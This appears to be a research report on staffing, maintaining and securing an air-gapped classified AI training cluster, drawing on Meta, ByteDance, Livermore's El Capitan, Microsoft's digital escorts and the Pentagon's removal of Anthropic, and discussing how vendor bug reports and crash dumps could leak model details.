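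Storage drives are a clearer case, since they are designed to keep data. NSA rules for classified solid-state drives call for grinding them into particles no larger than two millimetres. Some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep defective parts and still receive replacements. Without such a contract, the lab has to buy a new part each time one fails.

Meta's newer data allow a rough estimate of the cost. They include 213 interruptions from GPU memory and computing faults over about 74 days (inferred from the stated failure rate). At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have about 660 a year. If each interruption led to a $30,000 module being destroyed, replacements would cost about $20 million a year, or 3 percent of the chips' purchase price. The real figure should be lower, since a reset clears some faults and a bad chip can cause several interruptions.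 At ByteDance's rate, chips with silent errors would account for only about 65 of the destroyed modules, or $2 million a year.

The lab also needs more spares if replacements take longer to arrive. With 660 failures a year and a two-month wait for delivery and inspection, it would need about 110 modules in stock. These would cost $3.3 million, which is small compared with the price of the cluster.

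Destroying a part also destroys the evidence of why it failed. This matters little if other customers return chips with the same defect, because the vendor can study those and publish a fix. It matters more if only the lab's own code triggers the fault.

A lab can reduce these losses by testing a new cluster on the unclassified side, where it can return parts normally. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that administrators started using Livermore's El Capitan in June 2024 and that the machine moved to the classified side in March 2025. Half of ByteDance's faults appeared before deployment or in the first two months after it, and only another 10 percent appeared by six months, so a two-month trial would catch most of what a six-month one would. The trial makes financial sense only if the lab has unclassified work for the cluster, since leaving 20,000 chips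 idle for two months would waste about $73 million of computing at $2.50 per chip-hour.

### Software that makes diagnosis less urgent

If training can continue without the faulty machine, staff have more time to diagnose it. Meta's fault-tolerant method divides a cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each training a full copy of the model on different data. When a chip fails, only its group stops. Once the machine is replaced, the group copies the current weights from a healthy group and rejoins. In Salpekar and colleagues' test on 98,000 GPUs, the method cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 percent. A smaller test with 256 GPUs showed no significant loss of model quality.

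Meta had to write its own communication software for this because NVIDIA's NCCL couldn't easily drop and add members during a run. PyTorch 2.14 now offers part of the remedy as open source, with in-place rebuilding that Tristan Rice, one of Salpekar's co-authors, helped write. Its tool for recording communication failures also now works with any communication library, not just NCCL. An isolated lab can import these features with its ordinary updates, but PyTorch marks them as unstable, so code that uses them may need changes after later updates.

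Automatic draining removes suspect machines before anyone has diagnosed them. ByteDance removes a whole group of machines if necessary, replaces them with spares that have already passed their checks, and looks for the faulty one later. Wan and colleagues report that, with this method, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time training. Classified machines can use the same approach. LeGendre and Bertsch describe how Livermore strengthened Flux, the program that assigns jobs on El Capitan, so that it could detect and drain faulty hardware.

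Many failures can be resolved without replacing hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which it resolved 73 percent. But a successful restart doesn't prove that the hardware is free of faults. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every offline test, but the silent errors came back a month later.

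Software that restarts jobs automatically should keep a failure history for each chip and server. Meta traced its 37 numerical and silent-error interruptions to seven servers, after investigations that each took from several hours to several days. If it had identified the server each time and withdrawn it after a second failure, the seven servers would have caused at most 14 interruptions.

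## Bringing vendor engineers inside

Fixing some faults, such as a firmware bug that appears only in systems with thousands of chips, requires someone who knows the vendor's code. Since that person can't log in remotely, an isolated lab has to bring them inside or have someone else type in their instructions.

### Residents, visitors and go-betweens

A resident engineer works for the vendor but has a clearance, a desk at the site and an account on the classified network. Livermore has long had resident engineers from the makers of its supercomputers.

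A visiting engineer comes for a particular job. Visitors without a clearance work under escort, and the lab has to keep its secrets out of their sight. That is easy if the job is replacing a network switch, but nearly impossible if the engineer has to watch a real training run fail.

A go-between has a clearance and access to the machines, and carries out instructions from an uncleared expert outside.

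| Arrangement | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident engineer | An approved company, a personal clearance and, with few exceptions, US citizenship | Few experts qualify |
| Visitor under escort | A cleared escort who understands the work, and machines with nothing secret on show | The visitor can't see the problem as it happens |
| Go-between | A clearance for the go-between only | Slow, and the go-between may not understand the instructions |

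These are government requirements, and a private lab that holds no government secrets can set its own. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues replaces clearances with five levels of private vetting. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they have to work in pairs. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. If it can't, labs may need the government's help, and their vendors' engineers could then face the same waits as defence contractors.

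### Clearing a company and its engineers

Under the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, neither a vendor nor its employees may see classified information until the government has approved the company by granting it a facility clearance. A company can't apply for the clearance itself, but must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared company, according to CustomsMobile, which reprints federal regulations.

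Many applications fail at the paperwork stage. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a job board's guide for employers, reports that in March 2023 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of companies' initial packages. DCSA's *NISP Notification* told companies that the agency would postpone issuing facility clearances during a lapse in government funding, except for essential work. A large chip maker with defence customers has probably been through this process, but a start-up that makes a useful network library may not have.

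The engineers then need personal clearances. ClearanceJobs gives the average number of days for contractors' staff in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

Published times are often shorter because agencies used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3*, which still uses that method, gives 60 days for Top Secret investigations across the government. The Council also reports that the investigation backlog grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000, so waits could lengthen. All these figures are approximate. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 Government Accountability Office review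 that found errors in 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times.

An engineer who already has a clearance can start much sooner. The Council reports that accepting someone vetted elsewhere in the Defense Department takes up to two days.

Citizenship requirements rule out many of the engineers a lab would most want. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains that non-citizens can't get a clearance, only a Limited Access Authorization, which covers one programme and goes no higher than Secret. A regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile allows this authorization when a non-citizen has expertise that no cleared or clearable citizen can supply. A non-citizen who is a compiler's chief author might well qualify, but still couldn't work on a Top Secret cluster.

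### How many specialists a large cluster needs

A cluster of 20,000 chips would stop six to nine times a day at Meta's failure rates, and most of those stops need only a restart or a new part. Keeping three technicians on duty around the clock takes about 15 people, because a week has 168 hours and one person covers about 35 of them after holidays and training.

Harder problems fall into roughly six specialities: the compiler, the driver and firmware, the maths libraries, the communication library, the network switches, and storage. Covering each with two people, so that one can be away, takes 12 specialists and brings the total to 27. These staffing levels are assumptions, and a lab with strong engineers of its own could manage with fewer.

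Finding 27 people with clearances is not hard. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* puts the number of Americans with Top Secret clearances at about 1.26 million and their extra mid-career pay at $30,000 to $45,000 a year. The extra pay for the whole team would be at most $1.2 million a year, about the cost of leaving the cluster idle for one day.

The 12 specialists are harder to find than the technicians. A technician can learn to replace a GPU in weeks, but perhaps a few dozen people know a given compiler or communication library well enough to find an unfamiliar bug in it quickly. Some of them aren't US citizens, and some live outside the United States. For example, NVIDIA got much of its networking business by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, and many of those engineers still work in Israel. NVIDIA doesn't publish how many of its driver and compiler engineers hold clearances,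 so outsiders can't tell whether 12 suitable people exist. There are very likely enough for one cluster, or could be within a year. If several labs isolated themselves at once, they would compete for the same few people.

Vendors also have good reasons not to station their best people at an isolated site. A compiler author there would spend most days waiting for something to go wrong and couldn't easily work on the next release, because the colleagues and the source code are on the unclassified side. It makes more sense for the lab to get these people cleared before anything breaks, leave them in their normal jobs and call them in when needed. If a fault stopped the whole cluster and the only person who understood it had to wait 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, the idle chips would cost about $290 million.

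### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft faced the same shortage about a decade ago, when it wanted to sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had solved the problem with go-betweens it called digital escorts. The escorts were US citizens with clearances, and some of the engineers they worked for were in China.

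An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two would meet on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort pasted them into the government's system. The system held Impact Level 4 and 5 data, the most sensitive unclassified categories.

Pentagon officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the service. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with them, told ProPublica that this would have cost too much and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". In January 2025 a contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were "nice to have". The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China.

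One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an escort would have no way to tell, for example, that a script named "fix_servers.sh" was harmful. He also said Microsoft couldn't train the escorts to do the work, because only the people who worked on the underlying services knew enough to fix them when they failed.

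Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, defended the arrangement, pointing to training and audit logs, and considered the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has shown that an escorted engineer ever attacked the government. Crowley had also argued to officials that foreigners already write much of the software the government buys. This is a fair point, and it applies to AI labs too, since they run drivers and libraries written by engineers in many countries. But a vendor releases a driver to all its customers, any of whom may notice something wrong with it, while a command sent to an escort is seen by only one customer.

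Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. By the end of August the Pentagon had opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit. ProPublica found no mention of foreign engineers in the security plan that Microsoft had given the department.

In September 2025, the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using staff based in China, according to ProPublica. People from "non-adversarial countries" may still do the work under escort, but the escort must be technically qualified in the system. Vendors must also log who took part, the foreign engineer's country of origin and every command. NIST's guidance on maintenance by uncleared people already called for escorts who were "technically qualified".

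In December Congress wrote the ban into law and extended it to Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica reports that the law covers both direct and indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems and requires yearly briefings to Congress. Accounts differ on whom it bars. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even under American supervision, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. The difference matters to chip makers because a Chinese citizen who writes compilers in California could help with a Pentagon cloud system if the ban depends on location, but not if it depends on citizenship.

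The escorts' supervision had some value. An escort can stop an engineer from opening a file of passwords, but not from running a harmful command that the escort doesn't understand. A log lets investigators work out later what happened, but only if someone who understands the commands reads it.

On an isolated cluster, a go-between can also bypass the lab's import checks. The lab may scan every package, compare its hash and hold it for a week, and then let someone type in fifty lines dictated by an outside engineer. Those lines are imported software, and the lab should check them as such. The outside engineer can write them as a script and test it on a similar machine on the unclassified side. A lab engineer who knows the system well enough to object can then read the script and run it. This takes hours longer than entering the commands directly, but the lab can avoid most of that delay by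 having the test machine and the reader ready before anything breaks.

### How AI companies staffed classified work in 2026

AI companies now assign their security-cleared staff to classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and keeps control of their safeguards, including the programs that monitor for forbidden uses. An amended contract that Biddle published allows the Pentagon to send the company's engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

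These engineers help people use a finished model. Repairing drivers and network firmware is the job of the cloud company and its suppliers, so the contract is weak evidence about support for a training cluster.

Palantir's air-gapped offering of NVIDIA's Nemotron models comes closer, because agencies can train the models as well as run them. According to Mitchell, Palantir's software handles deployment, permissions and audit records, and customers can add NVIDIA's AI Enterprise, a paid software suite. Palantir and NVIDIA emphasise that the customer controls everything, including the weights. Mitchell doesn't mention engineers on site. An agency that adapts an existing model on a modest number of chips can probably do without them, since it can wait while someone takes a question out to NVIDIA. A lab with 20,000 chips standing idle would want its contract to name an engineer with a security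 clearance whom it could call.

### When a supplier leaves

A vendor's engineers can help only while the vendor remains a supplier. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best public example of what happens when a supplier of classified AI has to leave.

In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later told Vincent that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals.

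On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks the same day, but replacing Anthropic's products took much longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving off the products, which were then in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

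By 26 August, the day before the deadline, the Pentagon had removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. Two weeks later Michael also gave a figure of about 90 percent, though Palantir's Maven system had switched "months ago". Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. On 5 October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's news that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools.

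The whole process therefore took up to 220 days, including up to 40 for the last tenth. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, blames the delay on the number of systems Claude was part of. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but staff then had to disconnect Claude from each program that used it and get security approval for its replacement. Users also had to learn what mistakes the new model made. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones.

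The Pentagon's handover was easy in some ways, because Claude worked mostly as a chatbot on top of other software, not as an agent acting on its own, and it kept working throughout. Maven's users also reportedly liked the replacement, but that report comes from Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an incentive to present the change as a success.

Replacing a chip vendor would be far harder:

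| | Replacing a model | Replacing a chip vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Usually none | New chips, and often new servers and network equipment |
| Software | Prompts and connections to other programs | Drivers, compiler, kernels, communication library and the training code tuned to them |
| Approval | The new model | Most of the software stack |
| People | Users learn new habits | The lab needs a new set of cleared specialists |
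| Time | Up to 220 days at the Pentagon | No public example on a classified network |

The new hardware alone would cost $600 million, for 20,000 chips at $30,000 each. Clearing the new vendor's engineers at the Top Secret level could take eight months, though that could overlap with delivery of the chips. Rewriting and testing the kernels might take even longer, because researchers would have to check that training on the new chips produced equally good models.

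Losing a chip vendor would be less sudden than losing a model, however, because nobody would have to switch the chips off. The 110 spares estimated earlier would last two months, and after that the cluster would shrink by about 3 percent a year. The bigger problems would be that nobody could fix faults and security holes in the closed firmware, and that there would be no supplier for the next generation of chips.

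Michael's remedy for relying on one model was to buy several. With chips, a second vendor means a second compiler, a second driver and, on the earlier estimate, up to 12 more specialists to find and clear. A lab could start with a small cluster of another maker's chips, which it may want anyway to check results. It could keep its training code running there and get three or four of that vendor's engineers cleared. The small cluster wouldn't replace the main one, but it would let the lab rewrite much of its code before it had to.

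## How vendors helped build the nuclear laboratories' classified supercomputers

Livermore had about five years to prepare when it changed chip makers for its largest classified supercomputer. Sierra, which came online in 2018, uses NVIDIA GPUs, and its successor, El Capitan, uses AMD processors. Livermore moved El Capitan to a classified network only after vendors' engineers had spent years debugging its software. El Capitan is the best-documented precedent for an isolated AI cluster, because the laboratories involved have published much about how they built it.

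### The 2019 bet on AMD

Livermore shares El Capitan with Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories. Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship* describes the plan as of December 2019, in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would build the machine and AMD would supply the MI300A, a chip that combines an ordinary processor with a GPU.

The laboratories were taking several risks. AMD had almost no share of the data-centre GPU market, and the compiler in ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, was brand new. Nobody had run a production supercomputer on a combined chip of this kind, and the laboratories would not get test versions of the MI300A for another four years. The finished machine has 43,808 of these chips, according to *LC facilities resources*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide to its computers. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*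 (2025) puts the price at $600 million.

The laboratories also had to move old programs to the new chips. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) describes Ares, a physics simulation code about 30 years old that uses more than 60 libraries and has about 5,000 loops. Its developers couldn't take it out of service for long or rewrite large parts of it. They adapted it with RAJA, a Livermore library that lets programmers write a loop once and compile it for different makers' chips. Draeger traces the software investment behind El Capitan to 2015, four years before the AMD contract. A lab that had written its code only for NVIDIA's chips would have to do much of this work after deciding to switch to another maker's.

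### Test machines and weekly compiler releases

Livermore gave developers small AMD machines to practise on long before El Capitan arrived. These used AMD's MI60 chips in 2020, the MI100 in 2021 and the MI250 in 2022. Sandia News groups the test machines into three early-access systems, the last of which used the MI300A.

On the first system, Sandia's more complex kernels repeatedly crashed the ROCm compiler, so AMD sped up its revisions. By the third system, most of the early compiler problems were gone.

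A five-member Center of Excellence coordinated this work, with one lead from each laboratory, one from AMD and one from HPE. Auten and Epperly explain in *The Road to El Capitan* that the Center passed bugs and feature requests to the vendors and organised three-day hackathons, where developers worked on their codes beside the vendors' engineers. From July 2023, each code team met the vendors every week. Normally, new compilers arrived every month and hackathons took place every quarter.

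For long stretches, AMD released a new version of ROCm almost every week. Each time, Sandia rebuilt Trilinos, a five-million-line collection of mathematical software, and checked that its equation solvers still reached an answer. This routine cut the time needed to identify a bug from months to days.

The routine would have been much less useful across a slow air gap. If each ROCm release had needed a 60-day approval, Sandia would have been reporting bugs in a compiler eight or nine releases behind, and AMD would already have fixed some of those bugs.

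Sandia's engineers started debugging their codes for AMD's MI300A chip before they had one. ROCm 5.7, released in September 2023, could compile programs for the chip, so the engineers built their codes, found linking problems, and sent patches to AMD. When test versions of the chip arrived that December, the codes ran on the first day.

### Nine months on the unclassified side

Livermore used the full machine on the unclassified side for about nine months before moving it.

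| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March to May 2024 | HPE delivers and installs the computing hardware |
| June 2024 | Livermore's administrators get access, and the first users follow |
| October 2024 | Livermore formally accepts the machine |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | The three laboratories run unclassified codes while the vendors help stabilise the system |
| March 2025 | El Capitan moves to the classified network |
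| September 2025 | El Capitan enters production |

LeGendre and Bertsch list the tests that the machine had to pass. HPE had to finish its benchmarks on site, including one that trains neural networks, and at least three of the laboratories' unclassified codes had to run. Ares simulated a problem divided into 97.5 billion cells, with four times the throughput it had achieved on Sierra using twice as many nodes. (A node is roughly a single server.)

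Most of the vendors' debugging seems to have happened before the move to the classified network. Sandia News reports that compiler crashes and optimisation faults had ended by January 2025. Running on the whole machine then exposed new problems, but teams still had about two months to work on them openly with the vendors. They ran jobs on up to 11,000 nodes. Slow linking and some performance problems remained afterwards.

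This evidence comes from organisations describing their own success, and they are unlikely to publish a list of faults found on a classified network. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) confirms that El Capitan moved on schedule, but doesn't explain why it took another six months to enter production. Some of that time may have gone into fixing faults, and some into moving classified codes and data.

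### Sister machines and resident staff

Livermore kept two unclassified machines, Tuolumne and RZAdams, with the same AMD chips as El Capitan. A programmer whose code crashes on El Capitan can try to reproduce the crash with unclassified data on one of these machines, where AMD's and HPE's engineers can examine it much more easily. Livermore supplies its own compiler wrappers, small programs that correct common mistakes and work around known bugs. LeGendre and Bertsch recommend bypassing the wrappers when reproducing a bug, so that the vendor sees the same behaviour in its own software.

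Livermore also planned to try updates on Hetchy, one of its small test machines, before installing them on El Capitan, which would let administrators find a bad update without stopping the main machine.

Tuolumne has 1,152 nodes, about a tenth of El Capitan's total, and would have cost roughly $60 million at the same price per node. An isolated lab could reasonably pay for a copy that size to give vendors a place to work. But a copy that small can't reproduce a fault that appears only on several thousand nodes, so the months when all of El Capitan was on the unclassified side were particularly valuable. HPE's staff could also draw on what they had learned at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where HPE and AMD had already built Frontier, a similar unclassified supercomputer.

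Some vendor staff stayed after installation. According to LLNL, Jonathan Gutierrez, an HPE field engineer who had previously worked at both of Sandia's campuses, was to stay at Livermore's computing centre and help with daily operations. HPE hasn't said how many of its people work there or what clearances they hold. The published accounts also don't mention AMD's compiler developers working on the classified side, so outsiders can't tell how quickly one of them could look at a fault there.

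### What the laboratories maintain themselves

The laboratories reduced their dependence on vendors by maintaining much of the system software themselves. El Capitan runs the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS), a version of Linux that Livermore builds from Red Hat's. The laboratories created TOSS for clusters built from more ordinary hardware, and El Capitan is the first of their most advanced machines to run it.

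| Software on El Capitan | Who maintains it |
|---|---|
| TOSS, the operating system | The laboratories, starting from Red Hat's Linux |
| Flux, which assigns jobs to nodes | Livermore |
| Spack, which builds and installs software | An open-source project that Livermore started |
| RAJA, which adapts code to different chips | Livermore |
| Programming environment and network software | HPE |
| ROCm | AMD |
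| Firmware | HPE and AMD |

Trent D'Hooge, who led El Capitan's system software, told Auten and Epperly that choosing TOSS put the laboratory "in charge of our own destiny" and meant it could run the machine for at least ten years. Livermore can test updates, decide when to release them and fix most of the operating system without waiting for HPE.

Using one operating system also reduces training. LLNL's *Level-2 Milestone 7907* notes that staff and users already know TOSS from the commodity clusters, so administrators can use familiar procedures when El Capitan has a fault. Livermore has continued to add commodity clusters. Chen (2026), in *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity*, reports on the latest, which uses another supplier's network.

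The laboratories still depend on their vendors when they use TOSS. Version 4 is based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, which Red Hat will stop maintaining under its ordinary terms in 2029. If Livermore wants to run El Capitan until 2034, it will have to pay for longer support, move to a newer version or write more of the security fixes itself. It also still needs AMD and HPE to fix their firmware.

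As another safeguard, Livermore traditionally kept at least two compilers from different vendors on each machine. If one had a bug, a team could use the other while it waited for a fix. John Gyllenhaal, who leads the compiler team, told Auten and Epperly that this has become less effective because most vendors now build their compilers on LLVM, the same open-source project. A bug in LLVM can therefore appear in both compilers. An isolated lab that buys a second compiler as a backup should check how much code it shares with the first.

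### Venado and OpenAI's models

Los Alamos also used Venado, its NVIDIA supercomputer, for unclassified research before moving it to a classified network. The machine opened in April 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, 2024). In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models and move Venado to the classified network, where Livermore and Sandia could use it too.

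Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI would supply o1 or another model in the same series. OpenAI released o3 before it delivered the weights in locked briefcases that May, so Los Alamos received o3.

Keating says that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and that Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says only that the move came earlier in the year, before its announcement on 28 August. If Keating's date is right, researchers waited about four months after o3's public release to use it on classified data.

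Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". But moving Venado cut off several unclassified projects that had been using the machine. Livermore's researchers, by contrast, could keep working on Tuolumne when El Capitan moved.

Keating visited in January 2026 and named no model newer than o3, which had been public for nine months by then. Los Alamos hasn't said whether OpenAI has brought in another model since. Carrying in new weights takes a day, but a newer model may also need newer software, as DeepSeek V4 did.

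The next machines at Los Alamos will be Mission, for weapons research, and Vision, for less sensitive science. The government first announced them in October 2025, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). HPE will build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. In July, NNSA (2026) expected a first test server with only CPUs that summer, and full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Keating had reported in April that both machines would debut in the summer of 2026, so either the schedule slipped or "debut" meant the test server. PyTorch supported Rubin's GPUs by September 2026, so the laboratories will get full use of these chips well after commercial customers can.

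Livermore is also preparing a dedicated AI system. According to NNSA's evaluation, it will start on the laboratory's restricted zone, an unclassified network with tighter access rules, and eventually move to the classified network.

### How well the comparison fits an AI lab

El Capitan is good evidence that a lab can install tens of thousands of unfamiliar chips, debug them with the vendor and then isolate them. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary research after isolation, because people who simulate nuclear weapons often want their software to stay unchanged.

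Gonsiorowski, Gyllenhaal and colleagues (2023) report in *Level-2 Milestone 8551* that system updates had sometimes changed how a program behaved and ruined year-long studies. Livermore therefore arranges its software so that updates don't affect programs users have already built. Teams extensively check certain versions of a program, called "golden" executables, and use them for the life of the machine. Livermore also adds new software, including fresh Python packages every weekday, but users can ignore an update for years if they need to.

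A frontier lab can't work that way, because its researchers change the training code every day, and a better kernel or a new method may be worth millions of dollars in computing time. Their work is more like Sandia's before March 2025, when Sandia kept adapting its codes while AMD kept changing the compiler. The nuclear laboratories did that work on the unclassified side and met AMD's engineers in person every few months, so their experience doesn't show that anyone could do it across an air gap.

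A lab using NVIDIA's chips would probably need less help than Sandia did, because CUDA is far more mature than ROCm was in 2019. Frontier labs also train their models with a fairly small set of operations, while a weapons code may contain thousands of different loops. But these labs are often among the first to run a new chip at full scale, which is when the remaining bugs appear.

Frontier labs also replace hardware faster than the nuclear laboratories do. Livermore's last two flagship machines came online about six years apart, and Keating reports that the average life of a Los Alamos supercomputer has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. Frontier labs add new chips every year. If a lab bought the same number of chips each year, kept them for three years and debugged each batch on the unclassified side for nine months, as Livermore did, a quarter of its chips would be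 outside the air gap at any time. The lab could use those chips for less sensitive experiments. A three-month trial would reduce the share to about 8 percent.

Vendors should have at least as much incentive to help a frontier lab as they had to help the nuclear laboratories. AMD needed a prominent customer in 2019, and Sandia News says the laboratories' code teams gained direct influence over AMD's plans for ROCm. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips can ask for the same attention, including early test machines and engineers who attend its hackathons. It would have to put these terms in the contract before it isolated its network.

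The hardest part of Livermore's method for an AI lab to copy is its use of unclassified programs. Ares can run outside the classified network, so AMD's engineers can help debug the same code that weapons scientists later use with secret data. An AI lab's training code is one of its main secrets. The lab could give the vendor an open-weight model of similar design to test with, which would catch many faults in the driver, network and standard libraries, but not a compiler bug that only the lab's own kernels trigger.

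## Asking for outside help without leaking secrets

Staff at an isolated lab can write down many of their questions for a vendor, carry them out of the lab and send them as any other customer would, so the lab doesn't need a cleared engineer for every question. But vendors also ask for detailed files describing the customer's machines and programs, and the lab has to decide which details it can release.

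### What a bug report contains

NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) lists what a customer should send to the server's maker: the operating system and driver versions, the steps already tried, the full log behind any error message, and logs from the diagnostic tools and from the software that manages the links between GPUs. If a user's program is involved, NVIDIA also wants the framework, its version and, if possible, a link to the source code.

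Much of the rest comes from a script called nvidia-bug-report.sh. According to Debian's manual page, *nvidia-bug-report.sh*, the script needs root privileges, which give it access to nearly everything on the machine. *Using the nvidia-bug-report.log file to troubleshoot your system*, a guide from the GPU cloud company Lambda, shows that the script collects an inventory of the hardware, the driver's settings, the processes using each GPU, the state of the links and the system journal. The journal records messages from all kinds of programs, such as Jupyter in Lambda's example, which researchers use for notebooks.

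Staff can read most of this file before releasing it, but the script usually also runs a program called nvidia-debugdump, and NVIDIA says only its internal engineering tools can interpret the output. The lab's reviewers therefore can't check that output, and an attacker inside the network could hide stolen data in it. The lab should delete the output or have a cleared NVIDIA engineer read it on site.

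Vendors routinely ask for this log. NVIDIA's *If you have a problem, PLEASE read this first* tells users of its public forum to attach the log whenever they post a problem, and NVIDIA's *RMA Process* includes it in the checklist for returning a faulty GPU.

### What an outsider could infer

Nscale's *Logs for troubleshooting*, from another GPU cloud company, warns customers that these files may include server names, network addresses and serial numbers, and advises them to check before sharing. An AI lab has more to check for than most customers:

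| Item sent | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| System logs | Server names, other programs in use, and software versions, which show which security holes are still open |
| Serial numbers | What the lab bought, and which supplier or delivery to tamper with |
| Communication logs | How many chips the job uses and how the lab divides the model among them |
| Profiler trace, a timed record of every kernel | The order of the model's operations, and how the lab keeps its chips busy |
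| Tensor shapes, the dimensions of the arrays a program works on | The model's width, number of attention heads and approximate size |
| Code sample | The technique itself |
| Crash dump that includes memory | Weights, training data and passwords |

Tensor shapes in a trace can reveal a model's size. For example, each of the 126 layers in Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose design is public, contains three matrices of 16,384 by 53,248 numbers. Anyone who saw those dimensions in a trace and counted the layers could calculate that these matrices hold 330 billion weights, about four-fifths of the model's 405 billion. The attention matrices account for most of the rest. If another log included the number of chips and the length of the run, a rival could also estimate how much computing the lab had used to train the model.

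A single ticket may contain only one of these clues, but the vendor keeps all the lab's tickets together.

### A dump of one GPU's memory

A crash dump is the only file in a normal support request that is likely to contain a large amount of the model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the weights are spread evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of them, so a full dump of one GPU contains an eighth of the model. That is two and a half years' allowance under RAND's example SL4 limit of 50 gigabytes a year. In training, a lab may spread the weights over a thousand chips or more. Each dump would then contain perhaps a gigabyte of weights, along with training data and intermediate results.

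NVIDIA's software writes a core dump after an error only if somebody turns the feature on. The dump then includes every region of memory the software can reach, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025), a guide for vLLM's users, calls full dumps impractical for large models because they run to hundreds of gigabytes, and recommends settings that leave the memory out. The smaller dump still identifies the kernel that failed and, if engineers compiled the program with the right option, the exact line of code. NVIDIA also offers a setting that logs the error without writing a dump.

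An isolated lab should make these settings the default on every machine, because an engineer dealing with a crash at night may forget them. Administrators can put them in the script that launches jobs, since settings in place before CUDA starts override any that a program later requests through NVIDIA's programming interface. Engineers should also avoid naming kernels after secret methods, because the names would appear even in a dump that leaves out memory contents.

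### When support data reached attackers

A hacking group operating from China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, then forged tokens to get into email accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to a crash dump from a signing system that failed in April 2021, an explanation Microsoft later had to correct. In the original account, the dump should have left out the key, but Microsoft thought a timing bug had let it through. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging system on the internet-connected corporate network. Scanners missed the key, and the hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that system.

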